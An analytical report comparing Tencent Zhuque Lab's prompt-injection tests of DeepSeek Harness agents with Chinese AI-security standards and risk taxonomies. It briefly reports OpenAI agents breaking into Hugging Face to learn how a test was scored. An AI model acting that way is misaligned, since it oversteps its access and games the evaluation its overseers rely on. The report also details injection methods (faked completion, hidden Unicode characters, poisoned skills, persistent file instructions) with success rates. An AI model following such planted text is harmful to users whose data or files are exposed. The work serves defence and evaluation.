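| Escape | 8.6% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Confusing format | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Baseline (plain instruction) | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Splitting into pieces | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error for a rate p measured over n runs would be roughly:

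1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For faked completion in text, this gives 17.0% ± 3.1 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 5.7% ± 1.9 points. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The writing targets cannot explain faked completion's success either. It succeeded in about 95 of the 560 text runs. Only 48 of those runs had writing targets, so even if all 48 succeeded, at least 47 of the 512 action runs must have succeeded too. That is 9.2%, well above the 2.5% average for action targets. The baseline's 32 successes, however, could all have come from writing targets. Faked completion therefore made the agent act, which matters in practice.

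In one of the lab's two detailed cases, a user asked an agent to summarize quarterly updates on a web page. The page described extra file operations as follow-up to a finished process, and the agent called the simulated command tool to carry them out in a test folder. The lab's illustration of the case shows an agent deleting a company's business directory, which did not happen in the test.

The trick probably works because the model can't reliably tell who wrote a status message. Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, studied a related weakness in systems that retrieve documents and hand them to a model. An attacker can write text that imitates the system's own metadata or policy, and it can look as official to the model as the real thing. Because the text doesn't need to give a command, a filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would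 probably miss it.

Most of the elaborate methods did worse than the plain instruction. The lab does not give rates for the seven methods missing from the table, but the overall average implies that they succeeded about 2.8% of the time, roughly half as often as the baseline. The model may have failed to understand some of the disguises, as with the ciphers in jailbreak tests. An attacker who picked methods at random would succeed 5.3% of the time, but a real attacker would choose the best one.

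The two judges disagreed most about obfuscation attacks. The rule judge counted 13.6% of them as successes and the LLM judge about 9%. Zhuque Lab explains that a matching word or detail can show that an attack changed the agent's behaviour without proving that the attacker got the full result. The LLM judge counted more successes than the rule judge for some other methods, which partly explains why their totals were nearly equal.

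### Hidden characters and skills

Each channel's rate comes from 455 runs per format (35 targets × 13 methods). The lab reports detailed results for eight of the 16 channels, using the rule judge. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between the formats, again assuming the runs are independent.

| Channel | Text | Files | Difference (points) | Margin of error (points) |
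|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden characters | 0.0% | 25.5% | +25.5 | ±4.0 |
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% | +1.7 | ±4.7 |
| Chat messages | 9.5% | 1.3% | −8.2 | ±2.9 |
| Translated text | 7.9% | 8.8% | +0.9 | ±3.6 |
| Documents | 5.5% | 7.3% | +1.8 | ±3.2 |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% | −3.1 | ±2.8 |
| Web pages | 5.1% | 4.4% | −0.7 | ±2.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 3.5% | 5.3% | +1.8 | ±2.7 |

Hidden characters are Unicode symbols that take up no space on the screen, so people can't see the secret text that the model receives. Attacks using them succeeded in about 116 of 455 runs in files and never succeeded in plain text. At least 77 of those successes must have involved action targets, by the same reasoning as for faked completion.

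The zero rate for plain text is suspicious because attacks through every other channel in the table worked at least occasionally. Perhaps the plain-text route dropped the hidden characters, or passed them on in a form the model could not read, while the software that opened files turned them into ordinary text. Zhuque Lab attributes the difference to how files represent content but does not trace the exact cause. A developer who pastes attacks into a chat window and sees them fail has learned little about whether they would work in an uploaded file.

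Chat messages showed the opposite pattern, with more successes in text. The difference for PDF metadata barely exceeds its margin of error, and one such result among eight comparisons would not be surprising even if the format had no effect. The differences for documents and spreadsheets, which the lab also describes as riskier in file form, are small enough to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows, because all the runs reused the same 35 targets.

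Skills were the only channel in the table through which attacks often succeeded in both formats. An agent loads a skill in order to follow it, so it is more likely to follow an instruction inside one than an instruction in a web page. In the lab's second case, the agent loaded a skill for summarising PDFs. The skill contained a processing record with several fields that looked harmless separately but together told the agent to send out the user's contacts. The agent called the simulated email tool to do so.

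### Comparison with other tests

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison. It also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but in a different harness, OpenCode. Poisoned skills succeeded in 52.5% of its 139 tests. In Zhuque Lab's test, the success rate for skills was 13.7%, according to the LLM judge. The smaller study's margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain the gap.

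Several differences between the tests could explain the gap in results. Fujinuma and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the agent attempted the action, while Zhuque Lab also required the right details. Their attacks came from a benchmark designed for skills, whereas the lab used the same targets in all 16 channels, so many of its instructions may have looked out of place. The harness may also matter, but nobody has run the same attacks on this model in both harnesses. Zhuque Lab tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its results cannot show how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from DeepSeek Harness.

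*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek V3.1, an older model than the one Zhuque Lab tested, had a rate of 5.4%.

That is almost the same as Zhuque Lab's 5.3%, but only by coincidence. The lab's 2.5% is the closer equivalent, because nearly all the competition's scenarios required a harmful action. Participants usually had the harder task, since they also had to make the agent write a final answer that concealed what it had done. However, they could see the conversation in advance and adjust their attacks after each attempt, which helped them. Despite the low success rate per attempt, they eventually broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it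 faced.

Zhuque Lab did not adapt its attacks to the agents it tested. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (unrelated to CAICT), concluded from its own experiments that testers need to do so, because an agent that resists known attacks may still fall to new ones. By that standard, the lab's attack success rates are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

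CAISI also found that agents based on DeepSeek's models, up to V3.1, were far more susceptible to hijacking than agents based on leading American models. The competition's results only partly support this. DeepSeek V3.1 did much worse than the Claude and GPT models, but a Google model was the most vulnerable.

Zhuque Lab created fresh files for every run, so its test could not catch an instruction saved for a later session. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, studied attacks in which an agent saves an instruction in a local file and acts on it later. Each step looks harmless by itself. In a simulated workspace with GPT-5.4, these attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, while existing single-step injections almost never worked on the same model.

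### Defences against indirect prompt injection

Zhuque Lab bases its advice on the path between source and sink. It recommends that developers control what enters the model's context, check sensitive actions independently of the model, and review the skills, plug-ins and MCP servers that an agent can load. It tested none of these defences, but other researchers have tested versions of the first two.

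The lab recommends that software record where each piece of text came from and clean it before the model sees it. The software has to make this record because an attacker can write a false label into a document. The lab also recommends that the harness track whether a task is finished or approved, so that text on a web page cannot change that status. Tan and colleagues built a defence that uses origin tracking to find instructions from untrusted sources in an agent's sensitive files and remove them. They report strong protection against their delayed attacks.

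Fujinuma and colleagues cleaned skills with a second model, which they call a guardian. It either filters each skill when the agent opens it or rewrites all the skills beforehand. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both agent and guardian, filtering cut the attack success rate from 52.5% to 2.9%, and rewriting cut it to 5.0%. The model could evidently recognise most of the malicious instructions when that was its only task, even though it often followed them while carrying out a user's task.

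Filtering reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 88.0% to 83.8%, and rewriting reduced it to 81.0%. Filtering also makes the agent slower. A warning in the agent's own instructions adds almost no overhead, but it protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than filtering did. A general security policy reduced the attack success rate from 36.0% to 26.6%, and even a warning that named the exact attack reduced it only to 23.0%, compared with 12.9% for filtering.

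Attackers can try to get past these defenses by rewording their attacks. Fujinuma and colleagues tested 43 pairs of tasks and attacks, using the original attacks, translations and automatically discovered rewordings. They chose these pairs because the rewordings worked well on them. At least one version succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 81.4% of the pairs with no defense, 39.5% with rewritten skills and 18.6% with filtering. Choosing the pairs this way makes all three rates higher than they would be for ordinary attacks, but it does not explain why filtering worked better than rewriting.

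The lab's other main proposal is a check between the model's decision and the action. DeepSeek Harness already lets developers add a guard that examines each tool call before it runs. The guard can only block calls, and no other plug-in can allow a call it has blocked. The lab suggests that guards for email, payments and commands check where the request originated, how sensitive the data is and whether the user has confirmed the action. In the meeting summariser, a guard could block any email to an address the user had not supplied, even if the model had followed the hidden line.

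Such checks can block only what their rules forbid. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that lists the permissions each skill needs and compares every action with the list. Across three agents, it reduced successful attacks from 53 to 31, or from 35.3% to 20.7%. Some attacks probably still succeeded because they used permissions the skills needed. For example, a skill that emails minutes to colleagues needs access to email, which an attacker can use to send the minutes elsewhere. A rule restricting recipients would stop this, but whoever writes the rules would have to anticipate the attack.

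The lab says little about replacing the model, although DeepSeek Harness allows it. In the competition, attacks succeeded at 17 times the rate against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one. Most of these defences made less difference than that, but Dziemian and colleagues still call for protection outside the model, because participants found successful attacks on all 13 models.

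DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly to the test. In its *Safe Use Policy* for the harness, it warns that the agent may carry out commands embedded in content even when they conflict with its task. It recommends running the agent in a restricted virtual machine, installing only reviewed skills and plug-ins, and requiring a person's approval for any significant change. Zhuque Lab's test therefore measured a known risk. Although Tencent and DeepSeek compete, Zhuque Lab advertises that DeepSeek officially recommends A.I.G.

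DeepSeek's precautions depend mostly on the user. Human approval would probably have stopped many of the 641 recorded calls to sinks, since a user who had asked for a web page summary would have reason to refuse a file operation. But a user who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, and none of these tests measured how often people would catch a malicious one.

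## Which risks the documents count as model security

All 14,560 runs in Zhuque Lab's DeepSeek Harness test began with text from an imagined attacker. Tencent's researchers were already thinking about AI security in terms of attackers around 2020, when they worried mostly about systems that recognised faces and road signs. The list of attacks has changed a great deal since then. The lab's 2026 technical report includes many more kinds of harmful output than its first catalogue did, but it barely covers tampering with a model during training.

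### The AI threat matrix

*AISecMatrix*, by Wu, Fan, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab and Zhuque Lab, presents an AI Threat Matrix modelled on ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods that intruders use against computer networks. The matrix is undated but cites a June 2020 warning from Microsoft. Tencent Zhuque Lab calls it the world's first systematic framework for AI security threats. On 22 October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* announced a similar matrix, made with the research organisation MITRE and others, including IBM and NVIDIA. Tencent's claim can therefore be true only if its matrix came out between June and October 2020.

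The matrix follows an attacker through the life of a model. The attacker can start with the software libraries, containers and chips that the model will run on, then move to the training data, the training itself, the finished model file and the running service. Some of the examples need very little tampering:

- By poisoning 1% of the training data, an attacker who did not know the model's parameters could make it misjudge a chosen image half the time.
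- Changing 13 bits in a model of 93 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 0.1%.
- Black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit.

Attackers can also copy a model by sending it many queries and training a replica on the answers. According to *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix?*, the team graded each attack as well established, still under research or only a potential threat.

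All these attacks lead to either a wrong prediction or a leak of information. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are understandably absent, because an image classifier has no requests to refuse and takes no instructions that an attacker could replace. Wu and colleagues list "faults" among the dangers in their introduction, alongside fraud and malicious control, but all the chapters that follow describe deliberate attacks.

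### Thirteen risks in four documents

The table below compares the matrix with three later documents: the 2024 safety and ethics report, Tencent's September 2025 announcement of A.I.G, and the June 2026 technical report by Yang and colleagues. "Defined" means the document explains how the harm occurs, and "tested" means it describes a working test. The marks for the 2024 report are based on the summaries by Ding and Anderson, so the report may still cover a risk marked with a dash.

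| Risk | Threat matrix (around 2020) | Joint report (2024) | A.I.G announcement (2025) | A.I.G technical report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Defined: attacks on data, training and hardware | Mentioned: OWASP list | Absent | Mentioned: intruders may "poison models" |
| Model theft | Defined: copying through queries | Mentioned: OWASP list | Absent | Mentioned: intruders may "exfiltrate" models |
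| Jailbreaks | Absent | – | Tested: first of three functions | Tested: model layer |
| Prompt injection | Absent | Mentioned: OWASP list | Tested: scan of MCP servers | Tested: tool and behaviour layers |
| Privacy leaks | Defined: recovery of training data | Mentioned: privacy breaches | Mentioned: plug-in that secretly reads files | Tested: attempts to extract personal data |
| Infrastructure flaws | Defined: flawed libraries, exposed containers | Mentioned: advice on four parts of a service | Tested: scan for known flaws | Tested: infrastructure layer |
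| Prohibited content | Absent | – | Mentioned: "harmful content" | Tested: illicit and graphic material |
| Bias | Absent | – | Absent | Tested: separate harm type and judge |
| Misinformation | Absent | Mentioned: overreliance, in the OWASP list | Absent | Tested: separate prompts and judge |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Absent | – | Mentioned: bomb-making as an example | Tested: two sets of prompts |
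| Value misalignment | Absent | Defined: fit with human values and intentions | Mentioned: old behaviour may "bounce" back | Mentioned: "alignment" as jailbreak resistance |
| Deception by the model | Absent | – | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Absent | Mentioned: excessive agency, in the OWASP list | Absent | Mentioned: list of contributors |

Poisoning, backdoors and theft take up much of the matrix, but in 2026 they appear only in part of one sentence, about what an intruder could do to a model server that has no password. A.I.G checks for such servers but has no test for a backdoor already in the model. That test would be hard to build, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and many of A.I.G's users probably reach their models through an interface that reveals nothing about the training.

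Bias, misinformation and prohibited content appear in the lab's earlier jailbreak test but not in the 2025 announcement. The lab took much of that test from other researchers, so some of these categories may reflect the material it found more than a decision about what counts as model security. Their absence in 2025 is also weak evidence of such a decision, because the announcement promoted a new tool by its three main functions and was not a full list of the risks that concerned the lab.

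The entry for loss of control is based on a single phrase in the technical report's list of contributors, which credits Yong Yang, the head of Tencent's Security Platform Department, with proposing automated assessment of agents' "loss-of-control risks". According to the list, this led the platform towards execution risk, tool misuse and permission boundaries. Another contributor worked on "agent loss-of-control scenarios". The term seems to mean an agent that does more than its owner authorised, which is close to what OWASP calls excessive agency. Yang and colleagues do not discuss agents that resist correction or pursue their own goals, which would also be out of control.

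### Four layers and their evidence

Yang and colleagues divide the software that makes up an agent into four layers, according to what would prove that a flaw exists.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Kind of evidence | How A.I.G obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server without a password | Signature: a visible sign of a known weakness | Fixed rules |
| Protocol and tool | Hidden instructions in a tool's description | Semantic: what the code or text means | A language model reads it |
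| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals its developer's instructions | Behavioural: what the agent does in conversation | Another agent talks to it |
| Model | Answers to disguised harmful requests | Statistical: results from many attacks | A library of attacks and an LLM judge |

The argument is that no single method can provide all four. Matching text patterns cannot establish whether a model's answer is harmful, and a server's source code does not show whether its owner has left it open to the internet. For each layer, A.I.G uses the method that needs the fewest resources to produce the necessary evidence. For example, it checks whether a server runs an outdated program with a fixed rule rather than a language model, because the rule is faster and gives the same result every time.

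The infrastructure scan has 107 rules for recognising programs and 1,443 for known flaws in 75 of them. It first requests a page from the server and looks for a sign of the program, such as its title or icon. Then it requests the version number and compares it with the versions known to be flawed. AI projects number their releases irregularly, so A.I.G converts the numbers to a common form, which loses some information. For instance, it treats the label "latest" as the highest possible version, so a copy installed under that label a year ago would pass as up to date.

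Yang and colleagues describe this method as nearly free of false positives. That is believable when A.I.G confirms a flaw directly, for example by requesting a settings file and finding a real password in it. But 87 of the rules apply to every version of a program, and if the scan cannot find the version number, it reports every flaw listed in its rules for that program. The lab chose this approach to miss fewer flaws, but it presumably causes some false alarms. The technical report grades such findings as less certain, which helps users decide what to check first.

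The scheme matches layers to kinds of evidence too strictly. The evidence a tester needs depends on whether they are asking if something can happen or how often it does, and both questions make sense at every layer. One harmful answer is enough to prove that a model's safeguards can fail, and testing an agent's behaviour can require statistical evidence, as it did in the lab's own DeepSeek Harness test two months later.

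### "Alignment" as resistance to jailbreaks

Yang and colleagues describe the model layer as a test of alignment. They call it an "alignment failure" when a model answers an encoded request for help with making a weapon. They measure how often someone can get a model "to produce content it should refuse". Tencent's 2024 report used "alignment" more broadly, to mean how well an AI system's behaviour and objectives fit what people value and intend.

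A.I.G's datasets consist of harmful prompts, so the meeting summariser would get a perfect score if it refused every one, however cleverly disguised. It might still invent decisions, flatter whoever called the meeting or leave out the objections of junior staff, without anyone trying to make it do so. Its developer would have to find these faults in some other way.

The tests for bias and misinformation only partly fill this gap. They can show that a model will write a slur or a false news story when a user pushes for one, but they are less likely to show that a recruitment assistant ranks women lower when a manager asks a neutral question about the applicants.

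A model's objectives are even harder to test this way. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well. The scheme does not cover this kind of deception, and adding it would be difficult because a deceptive model would distort the statistical evidence that the model layer relies on.

Tencent came closer to describing a risk that starts in the model when it argued in 2025 that safety training has limits. Even in that account, the danger appears when someone uses a skilful prompt to bring harmful abilities back.

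The narrow meaning is useful because a lab can measure a refusal rate and a developer can improve it. But a manager who knows the broader meaning may mistake a good result for evidence that the model shares the company's aims.

### How other Chinese researchers sort the risks

The security company 360 has a background similar to Zhuque Lab's and also approaches security from the attacker's point of view. Its *大模型安全漏洞报告* (*Report on Security Flaws in Large Models*) is undated but describes events of 2024. The report covers three layers: the model, the frameworks that train and run it, and the applications built on top. 360 used its own language model to help review open-source code and found nearly 40 flaws. The report lists 35, all in the software around models, and 23 of these had an entry in CVE, the public register of software flaws.

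360 covers poisoning, backdoors, adversarial inputs and data leaks as risks to the model itself, so its list is closer to Tencent's old matrix than to A.I.G. It cites research in which poisoning 0.01% of a large public image dataset would have cost about $60. It also describes a backdoor in a chat assistant on the platform Hugging Face. When a user typed an email address, the assistant added an image link to its reply, and loading the image sent the address to the attacker. A.I.G could catch the leak if its tester happened to type an email address, but it doesn't search for hidden triggers.

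360 and Zhuque Lab also differ over jailbreaks. 360 treats a jailbreak as a kind of adversarial input, related to the tiny image changes that make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. It considers jailbreaks most dangerous as one step in a longer attack, in which the model's output leads to greater harm. A model fails the jailbreak test in Zhuque Lab's A.I.G if it produces harmful text, even if the text leads to nothing further.

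Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify risks differently in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, published in the academic journal 中国工程科学. They argue that existing lists of risks are fragmented, with some researchers tracing technical causes, others studying harm to society, and the two groups rarely connecting their results. They propose sorting risks by what triggers them. Four of their nine categories start inside the model: false statements, bias, poor awareness of the model's own limits, and leaks of private information. The other five start with an outsider, who may poison the model's training, craft misleading inputs, manipulate prompts, abuse the service or steal information.

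The paper's Chinese text uses *anquan* for both halves of this scheme. The English abstract uses "internal safety" for the first half and "application security" for the second, so the English terms differ by whether an attacker is involved.

A.I.G's tests overlap with both halves. They include false statements, bias and private information, which Jia and colleagues put inside the model, but approach them through a user who is trying to cause trouble. Tencent's Zhuque Lab is unusual in sorting risks by what a tester would have to show, whereas 360 sorts them by where the attacker gets in, and Jia and colleagues by who or what started the harm. This makes Tencent's scheme practical, but it can easily leave out risks that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate.

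### Security with and without an attacker

A risk that involves an attacker is easier to test because the team can state what the attacker knows, what the attacker can reach and what counts as success. Another team can then repeat the test. For example, if the meeting summariser should never email strangers, testers can plant an instruction to do so and check whether the summariser follows it. Serving its users well is a worthier aim, but two testers could disagree every time about whether the summariser had achieved it.

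Looking for attacks also tends to uncover flaws that somebody can fix. For example, 360 found that AnythingLLM, a program for building chatbots, would give its owner's access keys to anyone who sent a simple request. The developers could close this gap by checking who is asking. A jailbreak is harder to fix, because blocking one wording may leave others that still work.

Even with ordinary software flaws, people can agree on what an attacker could do and still disagree about whose job it is to prevent it. Ray, a framework for spreading computing work over many machines, runs code for anyone who can reach it over the network. Its developers regard this as the product's purpose and expect users to keep outsiders off the network. 360 replies that users often fail to do so, and that criminals have exploited this.

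The main objection to a definition that covers only attacks is that much of the harm from language models involves no attacker and would have to be dealt with elsewhere. Jia and colleagues sorted 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024. Six language models did the first round of sorting, and experts reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. In 255 cases, or 49%, the harm arose without outside malice, and in the other 268 someone triggered it deliberately. The cases came from research papers, incident databases and technical reports, so the split reflects what people studied and recorded and may not match how often each kind of harm occurs.

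In one case, researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions that patients ask about each of 50 common prescription drugs, without disguising the questions or using tricks. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious injury or death.

Jia and colleagues graded this case with DREAD, a scoring method from software security. It rates a flaw from 1 to 9 on damage (Da), reproducibility (R), exploitability (E), affected users (A) and discoverability (Di). They combined the scores as follows:

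impact = 0.6 × Da + 0.4 × A = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

probability = 0.4 × R + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × Di = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

The result was "high risk". Exploitability normally means how easily an attacker can use a flaw, but here it meant how easily a patient could run into one. The experts had to choose the scores and weights, so the figures are less precise than they look. The exercise still shows that a security team could adapt its methods to harm that involves no attacker, if it considered such harm part of its job.

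Agents make the objection more serious, because they can cause harm through actions as well as answers. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a case in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In such a case, the agent attacks another company without anyone having attacked its developer, so a test that checks only whether outsiders can hijack the agent would not reveal the risk.

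Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes three problems: an AI system may misbehave without an adversary, an attacker may craft input to control its results, or someone may use it to attack others. A.I.G's agent tests deal mainly with the second problem and its jailbreak test mainly with the third. The user is usually the victim of an indirect prompt injection, but is the source of the danger when asking for weapons advice.

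Testing with an attacker's methods also catches some accidents. Tencent Zhuque Lab introduced its June 2026 drill with the example of the assistant that gave away internal pricing rules, and stressed that "no one attacked you". A hostile tester who tried many wordings would probably have found the same leak, because the assistant responds to the wording of a request, whatever the user's motive. This supports the lab's approach where the same kind of request could cause an accident or serve an attack. It does not support it for the drug answers, because a tester who is disguising harmful requests has no reason to ask about the side effects of a common medicine.

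The lab's advice on defences also covers cases it did not test. A guard that stops an agent from emailing unknown addresses works whether the agent is following an instruction hidden in meeting minutes or acting unprompted. None of the lab's 14,560 runs measured how often an agent would try to send such an email on its own, which would require giving it ordinary tasks and clean documents and counting its calls to sinks.

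## Comparison with TC260's standards and risk framework

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, built its standard for generative AI services around what a model produces. Under that standard, a dangerously wrong answer about a prescription drug counts against a model even if the patient asked in good faith. Zhuque Lab instead builds its tests around what an attacker does, so the two cover many of the same harms but have few tests in common.

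Two sets of TC260 documents are relevant to this comparison. The service standard sets pass marks, which companies use to assess any public AI service they register with the authorities. The AI Safety Governance Framework is a much broader catalogue of risks and countermeasures. It sets no pass marks and has no legal force.

### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

The service standard began in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (full text in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). An appendix in both versions lists the same 31 risks in five groups, and providers write a bank of test questions that covers all of them.

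| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | 100 |
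| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | 140 |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 75% of which concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination. The bank needs at least 2,000 questions, so the provider decides what the other 870 cover. The provider must also update the bank at least once a month.

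For the main test, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks the answers by hand. At least 90% of them must be free of all 31 risks. The assessor then repeats the test with software that looks for keywords or classifies the answers. The pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a guardrail that removes bad answers. Zhuque Lab's test of finished agents is more lenient here, because the tester never sees the answers that a guardrail blocks.

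The provider also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. In a sample of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A model that refuses to discuss politics at all would therefore fail. A.I.G's jailbreak test doesn't check whether a model refuses questions it should answer, since its datasets consist of harmful prompts.

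Because the 90% mark is an average, a model can pass while failing every question in a small group. Suppose a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, 40 of them about sensitive services. A model that answered all 40 wrongly and everything else well would score about 98%. The refusal test would not catch this failure, because its bank has to cover only the first two groups. It is more likely to catch failures on political content. A model that failed every question on three of the eight political risks could still score 92.5% on the main test, but if a refusal bank of 500 had 20 questions on each of those risks, the model would refuse only about 88% of the bank and fail.

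A score also depends on who wrote the questions. Under the 2024 version, a provider could run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and three responsible people had to sign an in-house report. The signatures make clear who is responsible for a false report, but a provider can still use easy questions. If two companies each score 95% on their own question banks, the scores don't show which model is safer.

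### What changed between the versions

The 2025 version focuses more on attacks on models. In 2024, TC260 told providers to monitor inputs for denial-of-service attacks, cross-site scripting and injection attacks, which are threats to almost any website. The 2025 list consists of injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. Providers must also regularly inspect their models for backdoors, a check that A.I.G cannot perform. The 2025 version also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device.

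The 2024 version required companies that built on somebody else's foundation model to use one already registered with the authorities, and it required an assessment of the supply of chips and software. GB/T 45654-2025 contains neither rule. It also omits an earlier passage that instructed providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. That passage had no accompanying test, so dropping it may have little practical effect.

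The legal weight of the numbers also changed. The 90% requirement is in the new standard's main text, but the question-bank sizes and the two refusal rates are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The list of 31 risks, which was normative in 2024, now has the same label. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, although officials use it when they register and test services. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

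Under the 2024 version, providers were supposed to act, for instance by suspending the service, when a user entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set their own limits. If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A strict limit could therefore be a useful defence against jailbreaks that rely on repeated sampling, but only if the provider's filter recognises the attempts as harmful. Well-disguised attempts evade the filter, and an attacker can also get around the limit by opening more accounts.

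### Plain questions and disguised ones

Neither version requires anyone to try a jailbreak or plant an instruction in a document. The closest requirement is that providers monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks. To check this, GB/T 45654-2025 tells the assessor to review the provider's monitoring rules, its plan for detecting malicious inputs and its logs. The check for backdoors also consists of reviewing plans and records. A provider whose records are in order could therefore pass even if its detector missed most attacks.

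The model itself must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously induce" illegal content, but jailbreaks are designed to make harmful requests less obvious.

A conscientious provider could still include jailbreaks. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of questions for use during training and defines these as questions that can make the target model produce risky output. Disguised requests fit that definition well, but a provider that used only plain questions would also comply.

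Wang Zhiwei, an official at the data and technology centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has described much the same gap. In a September 2026 news report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, he called for regular professional testing of guardrails, polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and described the lack of it as urgent. Zhuque Lab's tools could do part of the guardrail testing.

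This example uses invented numbers to show how large the gap could be. The maker of the meeting summariser turns it into a public chatbot and has it assessed. An assistant then uses one of A.I.G's operators to rewrite all the harmful questions as scenes with characters, and gives them to the same model.

| Test | Plain questions | Role play | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 940 of 1,000 (94%) | 658 of 1,000 (65.8%) | At least 90% |
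| Harmful questions refused | 291 of 300 (97%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | At least 95% |
| Harmless questions refused | 9 of 300 (3%) | Not rewritten | At most 5% |

The first row assumes that the 60 original failures remain failures and that 30% of the other 940 questions now produce unsafe answers:

60 + 0.30 × 940 = 342 unsafe answers

The model passes the official test by a wide margin but fails badly on questions with the same meaning. Some transforms could also cause errors in the assessor's software. The standard's reference method calls for the provider's keyword list to contain at least 10,000 words, but an answer in code might contain none of them, and a keyword check would count it as clean.

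The maker might respond by training the chatbot to refuse anything that looks like role play. The chatbot's results on the harmful questions would recover, and its rate of refusing harmless questions might stay at 3%, because those questions aren't framed as role play. But it would also refuse a teacher who asked for a scene between two historical figures. To catch this, the assessor would have to apply the same transformations to the harmless questions. That test would combine Zhuque Lab's attacks with the standard's check for needless refusals, and neither organisation's documents describe it.

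Some real results are more extreme than the invented numbers. In Ying and colleagues' CNSafe test, DeepSeek-V3 answered an average of 90.7% of plain Chinese requests safely, just above the standard's pass mark, but it failed on nearly all the jailbreak prompts in many categories. The test was not an official assessment, but it is good evidence that a model can be very vulnerable to disguised questions even when it is close to compliant on plain ones.

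### The risk framework

The service standard covers text and images that somebody requested. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published in September 2024, is much broader and lists 26 risks in two classes. Thirteen are inherent in the technology and arise from models, data or the systems they run on. They include poisoned training data, stolen or altered models, adversarial attacks and false output. The other thirteen come from how the technology is used, for example in cyberattacks, weapons development or propaganda.

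TC260 uses *anquan* broadly. It includes supply-chain security among the inherent risks, and by this it means foreign export restrictions on chips and software as well as attacks by intruders. OWASP's list, which Tencent used in its 2024 report, uses the same phrase for flawed components and datasets. TC260 also translates *anquan* inconsistently, with "safety" in the title of the framework and "security" in its own English title for the service standard.

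TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and added a third class of risks for wider effects on society. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, lists job losses and pressure on energy supplies among these effects. The new version also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

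Under this scheme, two agents with the same weakness could need different levels of protection. The meeting summariser might pose a low risk in a small office and a much higher one in a ministry. Zhuque Lab's attack success rate would be the same in both places, so it can't replace a judgement about the consequences.

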